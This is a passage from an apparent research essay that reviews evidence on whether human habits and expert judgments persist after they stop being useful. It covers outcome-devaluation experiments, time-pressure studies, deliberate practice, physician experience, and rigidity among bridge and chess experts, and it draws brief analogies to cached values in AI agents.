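Adams and Dickinson's outcome devaluation test does this with rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. Hungry rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters make the pellets unattractive by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. Finally, the rats return to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

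Withholding the pellets is essential because a rat that received one could immediately learn that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. Without pellets, a rat can respond to the change only by combining its knowledge that pressing brings pellets with its new dislike of them.

After moderate training, rats press a lever less for devalued food than for food they still want. After extensive training, they keep pressing for the devalued food, which researchers call a habit. According to the review *Hierarchical Action Control*, the usual explanation is that repetition strengthens a direct link between the situation and the response until that link outweighs the rat's knowledge of what the response brings.

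The test shows whether the rat uses what the outcome is worth now, which makes it the closest laboratory equivalent of testing for a cached instrumental value. It can't distinguish a stored action (when you see the lever, press it) from a stored value (pressing is good), because either would keep the rat pressing.

### Attempts to reproduce the result in people

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, adapted the experiment for people in a brain scanner. Participants saw abstract pictures and pressed a key as often as they liked. Some presses earned M&Ms when one picture was showing and corn chips when another was. One group trained for two eight-minute sessions on a single day, the other for twelve sessions over three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and went back to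 the task for three minutes without rewards.

The one-day group pressed less for the snack they were tired of, but the three-day group, like the overtrained rats, did not. Over the three days, part of the putamen, a region deep in the brain, also became more active when the pictures appeared. But the final analysis included only 16 people in one group and 15 in the other, and for years this was the only experiment to show that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation.

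De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce the same effect and failed each time. In one attempt, people pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group had 6 training trials and the other 99, and then the experimenters disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. The longer training did not make people more likely to keep protecting that wrist.

Two of the five attempts copied the snack experiment closely, with 64 and 51 participants. In the smaller one, the three-day group had pressed the keys 11,407 times on average and the one-day group 2,105 times. Both groups reduced their pressing for the devalued snack by similar amounts. But the three-day group agreed more strongly that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to, so the task felt somewhat more automatic to them.

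De Wit and colleagues point to one difference that might explain the original result, though they suspect it is minor. In all three experiments, participants heard that they could stop pressing if they no longer wanted a snack. Tricomi and colleagues gave this instruction only on the first day, so the one-day group heard it on the day of the test, while the three-day group had heard it two days earlier and may have partly forgotten it.

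Other replications have also failed, including *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain* (Gera, Bar Or and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors include Tricomi and O'Doherty. In that study and a multi-site one by Pool and colleagues, many people in both groups hardly changed their pressing after eating the snack. Both teams suggested that the task creates habits within a single day, so longer training would add little.

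Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer the simpler explanation that some participants still wanted the snack. People who feel full may want to save food for later, or may have stopped eating early because they felt watched. To avoid this, the researchers used money as the reward and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participant money. With 107 participants, longer training again made no difference on average. When they sorted people by how much they had adjusted, 40 of the 52 with long training fell into the more responsive group, compared with 31 of the 55 with short training, the opposite of what habit theory predicts.

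People who still rated the devalued outcome as fairly pleasant were less likely to stop working for it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed the data from the two earlier studies, although changes in hunger did not predict this. The correlation in their own experiment was only 0.32, so failed devaluation probably doesn't account for every apparent habit. It is still a serious problem for the test, because researchers can't call a response outdated until they are sure the person no longer wants its outcome.

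Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, also found no habits when they used a different test, in which the reward stays attractive but responding prevents it from arriving. The main exception is *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, which moved the training from the laboratory to a phone game. Longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation, but the most engaged players tended to stay sensitive, even though they had trained more and earned more rewards.

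### Old responses under time pressure

People may form habits in these experiments and then hold them back. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues tested this in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (2019) by controlling how long people had to prepare a response. Twenty-two people learned which of four keys went with each of four unfamiliar symbols and practiced for 4,000 trials over four days. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the symbols.

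When participants worked at their own pace, they needed about 44 trials to learn the new arrangement, compared with about 40 with a set of symbols they had hardly practiced. By this measure, four days of practice had produced no habit.

The researchers then played four evenly spaced tones and had participants press a key exactly on the fourth. The symbol appeared anywhere from 0 to 1.2 seconds before that tone. With less than about 0.3 seconds, participants could only guess. With between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, they often pressed the old key, and with more time they mostly pressed the new one. After minimal practice, they showed no such increase in old responses.

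Hardwick and colleagues explain this with a model in which the symbol always prompts the old response first. The new response takes longer to prepare and replaces the old one if there is time. The mistake therefore appears only when a person has to act after the old response is ready but before the new one is.

Another 14 people practiced for 20 days and 20,000 trials. They made the old response even more often when rushed, and they took longer to learn the new arrangement, about 76 trials. The model could predict the extra errors under time pressure without assuming a stronger habit. Practice had made the old response ready sooner, which left a longer gap before the new one was ready. Given enough time, the 20-day group could still respond correctly. The habit could therefore be explained as something a person either has or doesn't have, even though skill kept improving with practice.

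This is the best evidence that ordinary people acquire persistent responses in the laboratory, and others have replicated it. But participants wanted to press the correct key throughout, and the experiment changed only which key was correct. No reward they were working for lost its value. The experiment therefore shows that a stored action can outlast its usefulness, but it doesn't show that a stored value can.

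*Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the effects of two changes after the same training. In the online game, a character named Sam contacted organizations by phone or bicycle. Some organizations offered Sam a chance to meet people, and others offered time in nature. After six days and 1,440 trials, 28 players learned that two organizations had switched to the other method of contact. Another 29 learned that Sam was bored with one of the outcomes, so they should stop contacting the organizations that led to it.

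When the method had switched, rushed players fell back on the old one. With less than half a second to prepare, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 89% for organizations whose method hadn't changed. Old responses fell by about 28 percentage points when players had the most time. When an outcome had lost its value, extra time did not reduce the raw number of unwanted responses. But rushed players tended to withhold responses of every kind, and after Rafei and colleagues adjusted for this, time pressure had a small effect. Extra time lowered their index of habitual responding by about 0.06, compared with 0.41 when the method had switched.

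The small effect doesn't prove that these players had no habit. Withholding a response may be easier than replacing it, since a player can prepare the old response and not carry it out. But Rafei and colleagues also found that players had begun to forget what their actions were for. Players correctly matched 93% of organizations with outcomes on the first day, but only 79% by the seventh. The researchers corrected these mistakes before the test, yet players who had forgotten more still tended to distinguish less between wanted and unwanted outcomes, at least when the analysis excluded two players who had apparently misread the instructions. Some responses that look like habits may come from people who would stop if they remembered what the response led to.

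### Planning that takes less effort

Practice can also make it easier to take consequences into account. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) studied *model-based* choices, in which a person uses knowledge of which actions lead to which outcomes. A *model-free* choice instead repeats whatever has brought rewards before.

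In their task, people first chose between two pictures, A and B. Picture A led to one new pair 70% of the time and to another 30% of the time, and these odds were reversed for B. People then chose a picture from the pair they reached and sometimes won a coin. The chances of winning drifted, so no choice stayed best for long.

Suppose someone picks A, unexpectedly gets the second pair and wins a reward. A model-free chooser picks A again because A came before a reward. A model-based chooser switches to B, which usually leads to the second pair. From many such trials, the researchers estimated how model-based each person was on a scale from 0 to 1.

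On some trials, people also had to remember two digits and later report which had been larger in value or in printed size. On the first day, this digit task lowered the model-based score by about 0.12. A second group practiced the choice task alone for two days and did the digit task only on the third. Their score was no lower with the digits than without. Practice had apparently let them use their knowledge of the choice task while paying attention to something else.

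Economides and colleagues excluded 13 of 35 people from the first group and 7 of 30 from the second, mostly because they did badly on the digit task, so the result applies to people who could manage both tasks. *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* found that training made people faster on the same task but not more model-based. The two results are compatible, because Economides and colleagues saw a modest change without the digit task, and their main finding was about resistance to distraction.

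The trained participants may not have been planning at the moment of choice, either. Economides and colleagues suggest they might have worked out the implications at the end of each trial and stored the result for the next one. That would be caching, but because the person updates the cache after every outcome, choices could be quick without being out of date. The participants might also have learned a rule of thumb that imitates planning.

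Whichever explanation is right, a choice that takes little effort can still respond to changes in the world, so speed and resistance to distraction can't show that someone has stopped caring about consequences. Economides and colleagues didn't test whether trained people would stop if the coins became worthless, so their result shows flexibility only about how to reach a goal, not about the goal itself. They think the kind of training made the difference, because people in their task had to keep adjusting to new payoffs, while Adams and Dickinson's rats repeated one action for one reward.

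### From key presses to expertise

On that point, experts seem closer to Economides and colleagues' participants. In the letter-search experiments, targets never appeared as distractors until the day the two were swapped. A chess player learns that queens are worth keeping while also seeing games in which someone wins by giving one up. These exceptions may teach the player when the usual judgment doesn't apply. Jobs in which exceptions are rare, or in which workers rarely find out how they turned out, would be more like the letter-search experiments.

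The timing in chess is also very different. Most of the old responses in Hardwick and colleagues' experiment disappeared within a second, while even a blitz player averages several seconds per move. However, replacing one known key press with another is much easier than finding a good alternative in chess, so an expert may need far more than a second to override a familiar idea. The comparison works better for physical skills. Hardwick and colleagues mention drivers who reach for the gear stick with the wrong hand in an unfamiliar car, and a driver avoiding a hazard may have only half a second to react.

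For drawing conclusions about AI, it matters more what kind of content is stored. The responses that clearly persisted in people were shifts of attention and key presses. There is much less evidence that people keep pursuing an outcome after they have stopped wanting it, which is the case most like a cached instrumental value. The failed experiments don't rule out that such values can persist in people, because a few days of pressing keys for snacks is little practice compared with a career spent pursuing money or status.

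Participants in these experiments heard about the swapped letters, the new keys and Sam's boredom beforehand, so the tests measured whether people could stop a response they knew was wrong. A physician or a chess player usually gets no such warning and has to discover that a familiar response no longer works.

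## Studies of practice and continued control in top performers

Someone who keeps looking for weaknesses in their own performance is more likely to notice that a familiar response has stopped working. The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that top performers do this for years or decades, and that they keep improving because they don't let their skills become fully automatic. If he was right, greater skill doesn't generally bring less deliberation, so one premise of the inference from human experts to AI agents is false.

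### Arrested development

Most people practice an everyday skill such as driving or typing only until they are good enough, which often takes less than 50 hours. By then they hardly need to concentrate, but they have lost some control over the details and find it hard to adjust them deliberately. Further experience mostly repeats what they already do. Ericsson (2006), in *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice*, calls this "arrested development". Future experts avoid it through *deliberate practice*, effortful training with feedback, aimed at specific weaknesses. For example, a tennis player won't improve a weak backhand volley just by playing more games. A coach can feed the player easy volleys, then harder and less predictable ones, and finally work the stroke back into normal play.

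Ericsson's explanation is that experts build detailed mental representations of their task, which they use to plan ahead, monitor how things are going and find out what went wrong. For example, a chess player studying alone goes through a published game between masters and chooses a move at each turn before looking at the master's. If the two differ, the player tries to work out what they overlooked and changes how they judge similar positions. Serious players may spend up to four hours a day on this.

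Even typing involves planning. Fast typists read further ahead in the text than slow ones and start moving their fingers toward the keys earlier. When experimenters stopped expert typists from looking ahead, the experts slowed to nearly the speed of less skilled typists. To get faster, a typist can type 10 to 20% above normal speed for 15 to 30 minutes a day, notice which letter combinations cause delays, and practice those separately.

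However, deliberate practice also adds to an expert's cached judgments. Ericsson credits this kind of study with the chess master's ability to recognize a superior move almost at once. On this account, experts stand out because they then move on to problems for which they have no stored answer, and correct stored judgments that turn out to be wrong. That should help them drop outdated judgments, but only if feedback shows that they are outdated. A player who learns by comparing moves with a master's will probably pick up some of the master's mistakes too.

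Some of Ericsson's evidence fits caching as well as continued control. Expert pilots handled real emergencies better if they had practiced them in a simulator, but they may have just stored the right response. In *Deliberate Practice and Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson (2008) responds to the Dreyfus brothers' view that experts normally just do what works. He points out that almost anyone can treat a healthy adult's cold, and he thinks researchers should study rare or complicated cases, where some professionals reliably do better than others.

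### How much the violinists practiced

Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer published the best-known study of deliberate practice in 1993. Professors at the Music Academy of West Berlin nominated violin students who might become international soloists, and ten of those students took part. The researchers matched them by age and sex with ten good violinists from the same department and ten students from the music education department, which had lower admission standards. All three groups spent about the same total time on music, over 50 hours a week. The students estimated how many hours a week they had practiced alone in each year since they took up the violin.

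The better the group, the more its members had practiced. But the interviewers may have known each student's group and unintentionally influenced the estimates. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) therefore repeated the study in Cleveland with 13 violinists in each group. This time the interviewers didn't know the students' groups, and the students didn't know the purpose of the study.

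| Average hours of practice alone by age 18 | Berlin | Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Least accomplished violinists | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In Cleveland, the good violinists reported more practice than the best, though the difference could be due to chance. Both groups had practiced far more than the least accomplished violinists. Differences between groups accounted for 26% of the variation in practice hours, compared with 48% in Berlin. Individual totals by age 18 also varied widely, with one of the best violinists at 3,978 hours and one of the good violinists at 21,268.

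The top two groups in Cleveland may have been closer in skill than those in Berlin, which would make a difference in practice harder to find. The best Berlin students averaged 2.9 successful competition entries and the good ones 0.6. In Cleveland the averages were 13.3 and 8.7, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Still, the replication is strong evidence against the original claim by Ericsson and his colleagues that someone who has practiced less cannot catch up with the best, because a few exceptions are enough to refute it.

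Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald's meta-analysis, *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014), covered 157 results from more than 11,000 people. According to Macnamara's summary in *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports* (2016), deliberate practice explained 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. (Macnamara and Maitra give 23% for music.) The figure for games corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, which is substantial, but other influences could account for much of the remaining variation. Some of it is probably due to errors in measuring practice and performance.

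Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, objects that the meta-analysis counted activities such as attending lectures, which don't meet his criteria. This could help explain the low figure for education. It doesn't explain the Cleveland result, since Macnamara and Maitra used the same measure as the Berlin study. They also found that Ericsson's papers are inconsistent about whether a teacher has to design the practice, so they asked the violinists about teacher-designed practice separately. It predicted skill no better than solitary practice did. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, question whether Ericsson's view is testable.

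This argument is about how much practice matters. It isn't direct evidence about whether experts resist automaticity, because a violinist could practice deliberately for 10,000 hours and end up playing almost everything automatically, while another could practice much less and still pay close attention to every phrase.

### Physicians who have practiced for longer

Studies of physicians test one part of Ericsson's view more directly, that experience alone doesn't keep improving performance. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*, reviewed 62 evaluations that compared physicians by age or years in practice. In 32, more experienced physicians did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some. Thirteen found no relation, two found that performance rose and then fell, and two found overall improvement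 with experience.

The evidence was most consistent for knowledge, where all 12 studies favored physicians with fewer years in practice. It was weaker for patient outcomes. Of the seven studies that measured them, four found that more experienced physicians did worse on at least one, and three found no difference. Choudhry and colleagues warn that researchers may have looked for an effect of age, found none, and not reported it. None of the studies rigorously tested whether older physicians have better judgment in complex cases.

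Choudhry and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that physicians learn their methods during training and don't always update them. They suggest that physicians find it easier to add a technique that fits what they already know than to accept a change in theory, such as less aggressive surgery for early breast cancer. This resembles a stored judgment that persists, but the physician needn't be acting automatically. A physician who hasn't heard about a new treatment can think carefully about every patient and still make the wrong choice.

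*Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) compared physicians of different ages within the same hospital, using 736,537 admissions of patients aged 65 or over. The physicians were hospitalists, who specialize in treating hospital patients and usually work in shifts. Patients are therefore assigned largely according to who is on duty, so older physicians shouldn't systematically get sicker patients. The patients' measured characteristics were indeed similar across physician age groups.

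After adjustment, 10.8% of patients died within 30 days if their physician was under 40, compared with 11.1% for physicians in their forties, 11.3% for those in their fifties and 12.1% for those aged 60 or over. The size of the age difference depended on how many patients a physician treated. Among physicians with fewer than about 90 admissions a year, the odds of death were 19% higher for each additional ten years of physician age. The increase was 6% for those with 91 to 200 admissions and only 1% for those with more than 200, which is compatible with no effect.

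One interpretation is that treating many patients keeps a physician's skills and knowledge current. That would fit poorly with Ericsson's account, since a busy schedule is not deliberate practice. Causation could also run the other way, because physicians whose skills are declining may choose to treat fewer patients or be encouraged to by colleagues. The data also can't separate the effects of age from those of training. Hospital medicine became a specialty only in the 1990s, so many older hospitalists had started out in primary care, while younger ones trained with more emphasis on teamwork and clinical guidelines. Today's younger physicians might do just as well at 60 as they do now. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same physicians over time.

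Surgeons may differ from other physicians. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies, 14 of them about surgeons. Patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, though differences in deaths from the operation itself were inconsistent. The three studies of nonsurgical care suggested lower mortality with younger physicians. Ericsson had noted that surgeons improve with the number of operations they perform, and that they must deal immediately with the visible consequences of some mistakes. Fast feedback might explain the contrast, but the surgical studies defined "older" differently, and Heybati and colleagues judged every study to have at least a moderate risk of bias.

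### When attention to technique does harm

The psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr found that experts can perform worse when they pay attention to what they are doing, which is not what we would expect if experts benefit from staying in control. In *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (2002), they and two colleagues had experienced golfers putt while either listening for a particular tone or attending to their swing and saying "stop" when they finished it. The golfers putted less accurately when they attended to their swing.

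In a second experiment, soccer players dribbled a ball around cones. Experienced players did worse with their stronger foot when they had to keep track of which side of the foot had touched the ball. With their weaker foot, this attention helped them, as it helped novices. Because the same people showed both effects, the harm seems to depend on how well someone has practiced the movement, not on some general trait of good players.

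In *Thought in Action* (2016), the philosopher Barbara Montero, a former ballet dancer, argues that experts often think about what they are doing without performing worse. She objects that such experiments make players attend to things they would normally ignore. Golfers don't need to announce the end of a swing, so the announcement itself may have been the distraction. Listening for tones was also an extra task, which partly answers this objection. But a golfer can listen for a tone without timing anything to the swing, so the two tasks may not have been equally disruptive.

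Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain propose in *Cognition in Skilled Action* (2016) that automatic and deliberate control usually work together at different levels. Automatic processes carry out most of the movement, while the performer thinks about strategy and adjusts to the situation. A golfer might study the slope, decide how hard to hit the ball, and then leave the stroke to habit. On this view, the golfer must pay attention to the slope, but thinking about the stroke can do harm. The typists fit this view fairly well, since their fingers need little supervision while they read ahead, although reading ahead may itself become automatic.

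The putting and dribbling results fit both this layered view and the view that expert performance is automatic throughout. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary what experts attend to and how hard the task is. If expert performance is automatic throughout, thinking about strategy should disrupt it much as thinking about technique does, and doing an unrelated task at the same time should do little harm even in difficult conditions. If control is layered, thinking about strategy should help, and the unrelated task should start to do harm once the situation requires planning. On Montero's view, experts should also be able to attend to technique without performing worse, at least if they choose what to attend to and have practiced that way.

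Strong chess players search further ahead in complex positions, which is evidence against the view that expertise is automatic throughout. But a chess player's hand movements hardly matter, so chess can't show how much attention people can pay to a physical skill without performing it worse.

Layered control would also affect which stored judgments an expert is likely to correct. A golfer who thinks about strategy on every hole has regular chances to notice that a favorite shot doesn't suit the course, but few chances to notice a small flaw in an automatic stroke. An expert may also attend to strategy without questioning the goal, as when a surgeon plans each step of an operation carefully but never asks whether the patient needs it.

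## Experiments that change the rules or block the familiar solution

Psychologists have two main ways to test whether experts drop a stored judgment once it stops being useful. One is to change the rules of a game so that part of what the experts know becomes wrong. The other is to keep the rules the same and set a problem that the usual method solves, but not in the best way, then see who finds a better one.

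Among experiments on people, these come closest to showing whether a cached judgment persists after it stops being useful. The experts acquired their judgments over years of practice, and in the experiments that keep the rules the same, they have to notice for themselves that their usual method is a poor choice. But because the players want to win throughout, the experiments can show that someone keeps using a method that no longer works well, but not that they have come to value the method for its own sake.

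### Bridge under new rules

In the card game bridge, two pairs of partners bid on how many rounds they expect to win and then play out the cards. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg (1989) had experts and novices play against a computer under altered rules. Some changes affected only the surface of the game, while others affected its structure, such as a change to the bidding procedure that Wiley (1998) mentions in *Expertise as mental set*.

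Sternberg later summarized the results in *The Nature of Creativity*. A surface change hurt both groups slightly, and both quickly recovered. A deep change hurt the experts more than the novices at first, but the experts recovered from that too. Sternberg argues that experts make more use of the game's structure, so they have more to rethink when it changes. He doesn't say whether the recovery took a few hands or many, and the experts would seem much more rigid if it took many.

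Other accounts of the surface changes differ. *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* (Kilov, 2021) says that any rule change generally hurt experts more than novices, while *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) says that changes to the game's appearance hurt novices more. Sternberg's account probably deserves the most weight because he helped run the study. All three accounts agree that deep changes hurt the experts more.

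Bilalić and colleagues report that the experts still played better than the novices in the modified game. To use invented figures, if an expert fell from 80 points to 60 and a novice from 40 to 35, the expert would have lost four times as many points but would still be well ahead.

An experiment shows that old knowledge interferes only if experts do worse than people who never learned it, as happened in the letter-search experiments when targets and distractors swapped roles. A larger drop in performance than novices show isn't enough. An expert who forgot everything about bridge overnight would also drop a long way, by losing an advantage that the novice never had. Kilov gives an example from surgery, where researchers found that neither years of practice nor the number of keyhole operations predicted surgeons' performance on a virtual-reality simulator. Their experience didn't help, but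 it apparently didn't get in the way either.

Bilalić and colleagues object that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game, in which bridge experts are not experts. Kilov concedes that the changes were arbitrary. Both points are good reasons not to conclude that experts are inflexible in their own domain. They matter less if the question is whether stored judgments still work after the world changes, because testing that requires a new game. Stored judgments can also become outdated while the rules stay the same. Kilov imagines a chess player who relies on one opening and loses her standing when a good reply to it becomes widely known.

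### Accountants, baseball fans and bartenders

In a few studies, experts did worse than novices. Wiley describes one from 1991 in which Marchant and three colleagues had people read about a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions. Expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply the law correctly.

This is closer to a cached instrumental value than anything in the bridge study, because a deduction is a means to a lower tax bill and the accountants presumably had a stored judgment that these deductions were available. Unlike a physician who hasn't heard about a new treatment, they had just read that the deductions were no longer available. But they may have read the new law less carefully because they thought they knew the subject. Wiley cites a study in which experts in physics and music overestimated how well they had understood a text in their own field,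 while nonexperts judged their understanding more accurately. If the accountants did the same, they never took in the new rule, so the old judgment didn't have to override it.

Wiley's three experiments used puzzles in which people look for one word that goes with several others. In a made-up example, the words are *plate*, *wine* and *magnifying*, and the answer is *glass*. A baseball fan who sees *plate* may think of *home plate* and get stuck on *home*. According to Bilalić and colleagues, people who knew more about baseball did worse on puzzles whose words suggested a wrong answer from baseball.

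The interference is real, since knowing less about baseball would have helped. But Wiley designed the puzzles to mislead people who knew the game, and solving word puzzles is not part of knowing baseball. A stored association between words got in the way. Nobody in the experiment had to give up a judgment about how to play or what to value.

Another well-known result has not held up. Hecht and Proffitt reported in 1995 that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. They suggested that these workers keep using a way of picturing liquids that suits their work. Bilalić and colleagues point to a more controlled replication from 1997, in which people with more experience handling liquids did better.

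### Entrenchment and what might reduce it

The management researcher Erik Dane calls the loss of flexibility that can come with expertise *cognitive entrenchment*. *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (Dane, 2010) defines it as a high level of stability in a person's schemas for their field. Stable schemas are useful while the field stays the same, but they may make it harder to solve unusual problems, adapt to changes or come up with new ideas.

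Dane's main point is that entrenchment depends on people's work setting and what they pay attention to, as well as their expertise, so experts can avoid becoming inflexible. If this is right, two people with the same knowledge could adapt very differently, perhaps because one's job keeps presenting new problems. It would also fit Economides and colleagues' suggestion that training with changing payoffs keeps people flexible. In *Cognitive flexibility and adaptive decision-making*, Laureiro-Martínez and Brusoni (2021) similarly argue that flexible managers recognize when a habit is good enough and when they need to slow down and explore other options.

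Kilov suggests a more mechanical reason why a small change might cause an expert so much trouble. Some software is hard to update because many other parts depend on the part being changed. If expert skills build on one another in the same way, one outdated judgment near the bottom could disrupt a series of later ones. Kilov presents this as speculation, but it would fit the bridge results, in which a deep change did more damage than a surface change.

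Under all of these ideas, an expert could be more rigid than a beginner. If expertise itself is the main cause of this rigidity, the best experts should be the most rigid. Researchers have tested this in chess, where they can use ratings to compare several levels of expert on the same problem.

### A good solution that hides a better one

The experiments build on work by the psychologist Abraham Luchins, who in 1942 asked people to measure out amounts of water with three jugs. Suppose the jugs hold 23, 49 and 3 units and the goal is 20. One method is to fill the largest jug, pour off 23 units and then pour off 3 twice. A simpler one is to fill the 23-unit jug and pour off 3. After five problems that all required the long method, more than 80% of people kept using it when the short one would have worked. When Luchins then gave them a problem that only the short method could solve, 64% failed,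 compared with 5% of a control group that hadn't done the five practice problems. Psychologists call this persistence with a familiar method the *Einstellung effect*, from a German word for a mental set.

Solving five practice problems doesn't make someone an expert, so Pertti Saariluoma looked for the same effect in chess players. When a position had both a familiar solution and a better one, players chose the better one only 11% of the time. A matched group saw similar positions in which one piece had moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and they found the better one 69% of the time. Each group had only six players. In a related experiment with 12 players, the only two who resisted the familiar solution at some point were a master and a grandmaster, which hinted that stronger players might be less rigid.

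Bilalić and colleagues followed this up with 34 players, ranging from candidate masters to grandmasters. Their position could be won in five moves with a queen sacrifice that ends in checkmate by the knight, which every serious player knows, or in three with a less familiar mate. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win and thought aloud as they looked. Those who missed the shorter mate then saw the same position with one black bishop on another square, which ruled out the queen sacrifice but still allowed the mate in three. Another 24 players, of ordinary club strength, saw only this second version.

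| Players | Found the short mate with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | not needed |
| International masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | | 63% |
| Class B | | 13% |
| Class C | | 0% |

With the familiar mate available, international masters did about as well as class A players did without it, and masters about as well as class B players. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the familiar solution lowered experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill, or 600 rating points. This figure is rough because each group had only 6 to 11 players. But none of the candidate masters found a mate that all of them could find once a single bishop had moved, which is hard to attribute to chance.

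The queen sacrifice illustrates how the kind of stored content matters. To play it, a player has to ignore the stored value of a queen as nine pawns. These experts did so immediately, but then fixated on the sacrifice itself, which had become a stored action.

### Why the players stopped looking

Every player noticed the familiar mate first and then looked for a shorter one. The grandmasters took a median of 7 seconds to find the shorter one, and the players who failed gave up after 8 or 9 seconds. Bilalić and colleagues therefore argue that the stronger players didn't succeed by looking for longer.

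That comparison is weaker than it seems, because one group stopped when they found the answer and the other stopped when they gave up. A better comparison is with the version in which the familiar mate was impossible, where international masters took an average of 23 seconds to find the short mate, masters 44 and candidate masters 120. Most of the players who failed probably gave up long before they could expect to succeed. So the familiar solution may have done much of its harm by making further thought seem unnecessary, in addition to any effect it had on what the players could see. We can't separate these effects using the players' spoken comments, since a player who says he is looking for a shorter mate may still be thinking about the first one.

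In either case the players' answer worked, so nothing prompted them to doubt it. Twelve other experts, who had seen both solutions, guessed that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one, but only 18% of masters and no candidate masters did. These judges already knew the answer, which usually makes a problem look easier. Still, people who underestimate the effect this badly are unlikely to guard against it.

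### More natural positions

A mate that every player learns as a child could be an extreme case, so Bilalić and colleagues ran a second experiment with more ordinary positions. They gave 36 players up to five minutes to find the best move. Across the four harder positions, international masters and grandmasters found it 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. As before, everyone who missed a best move found it after the researchers removed the familiar one. In a fifth, easier position, all 36 players found the best move despite the familiar alternative.

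The familiar move was good enough in most of these positions, but in one it led to a forced loss. A quarter of the strongest group missed the right move there, so the effect can make even a very strong player lose a game.

The strongest players, international masters and grandmasters, saw the best move at once, before the supposedly familiar one, half the time, compared with 9% of the time for candidate masters. Some of their apparent flexibility may therefore mean only that the best move was familiar to them too. But they also did better when they didn't see the best move immediately. In those cases, they went on to find it 11 times out of 12, compared with 13 out of 24 for masters and 11 out of 32 for candidate masters.

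### When the exception no longer applies

In a third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues gave 12 specialists in a particular opening positions that called for a long-term plan. In the first position, a well-known pawn advance was the right plan. In the second, a white bishop stood on a different square, which made the advance a mistake. All 12 players knew this and solved both positions. In the third, the bishop stood on the same square as in the second, but a white knight had also moved, which made the advance good again.

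Four of the five grandmasters found the plan. None of the seven other players did, although most mentioned it before rejecting it.

These players had stored an exception, "don't advance the pawn when the bishop is there," and applied it after the reason for it had gone. Exceptions, like general rules, can evidently become outdated. The grandmasters corrected the stored judgment by deliberating. They were not satisfied with the other plans they considered, so they went back to the one they had rejected and worked out what the knight's move had changed.

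The design makes it hard to say how much of the rigidity came from long experience. The players had rejected the same plan only minutes before, which could have made anyone less likely to choose it. They were also all specialists in the opening, and knowledge that usually helps them may have misled them here. Testing that would require a comparison group of equally strong players who didn't know the opening, which the study lacked.

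### Does more skill bring more rigidity?

Grandmasters were the least likely to stick with the familiar solution, the opposite of what we would expect if skill made people steadily more rigid. The result counts particularly against that claim because everyone in the main groups was already an expert, so it can't just reflect the difference between knowing chess and not knowing it. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that more expertise cures inflexibility.

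The pattern is somewhat different if we measure how much the familiar mate reduced players' success instead of how well they did. The reduction grew with skill up to candidate master and then shrank. Class C players could not find the short mate even without the familiar one, so their success rate could not fall. Class A players found it 63% of the time without the familiar mate, and Bilalić and colleagues report that every player below candidate master whom they tried on the version with the familiar mate failed. Candidate masters went from 100% to 0%. The reduction was 82 percentage points for masters, 50 for international masters and apparently zero for grandmasters.

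This pattern could reconcile the chess and bridge results. Moderately strong experts' scores would drop more than novices' scores, but among strong experts, the better players' scores would drop less. The better players would still score at least as high in both comparisons. The turning point presumably depends on how hard the better solution is to find. A grandmaster looks flexible on a problem that defeats a master but may look rigid on a harder one, as one grandmaster did in the third experiment.

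The grandmasters who resisted the familiar solution may have relied just as much on stored knowledge as other players, since seven seconds leaves little time for calculation. Bilalić and colleagues think the best players have more finely differentiated patterns, so a small detail of the position can bring a rare solution to mind even when a common one is available. The equivalent in an AI agent would be cached values that become more specific, so that a familiar solution is less likely to block a better one, with deliberation helping in harder cases like the third experiment. Selection may also explain some of the grandmasters' resistance. The study compared different players and didn't follow anyone over time, and people who readily question their first idea may be more likely to become grandmasters.

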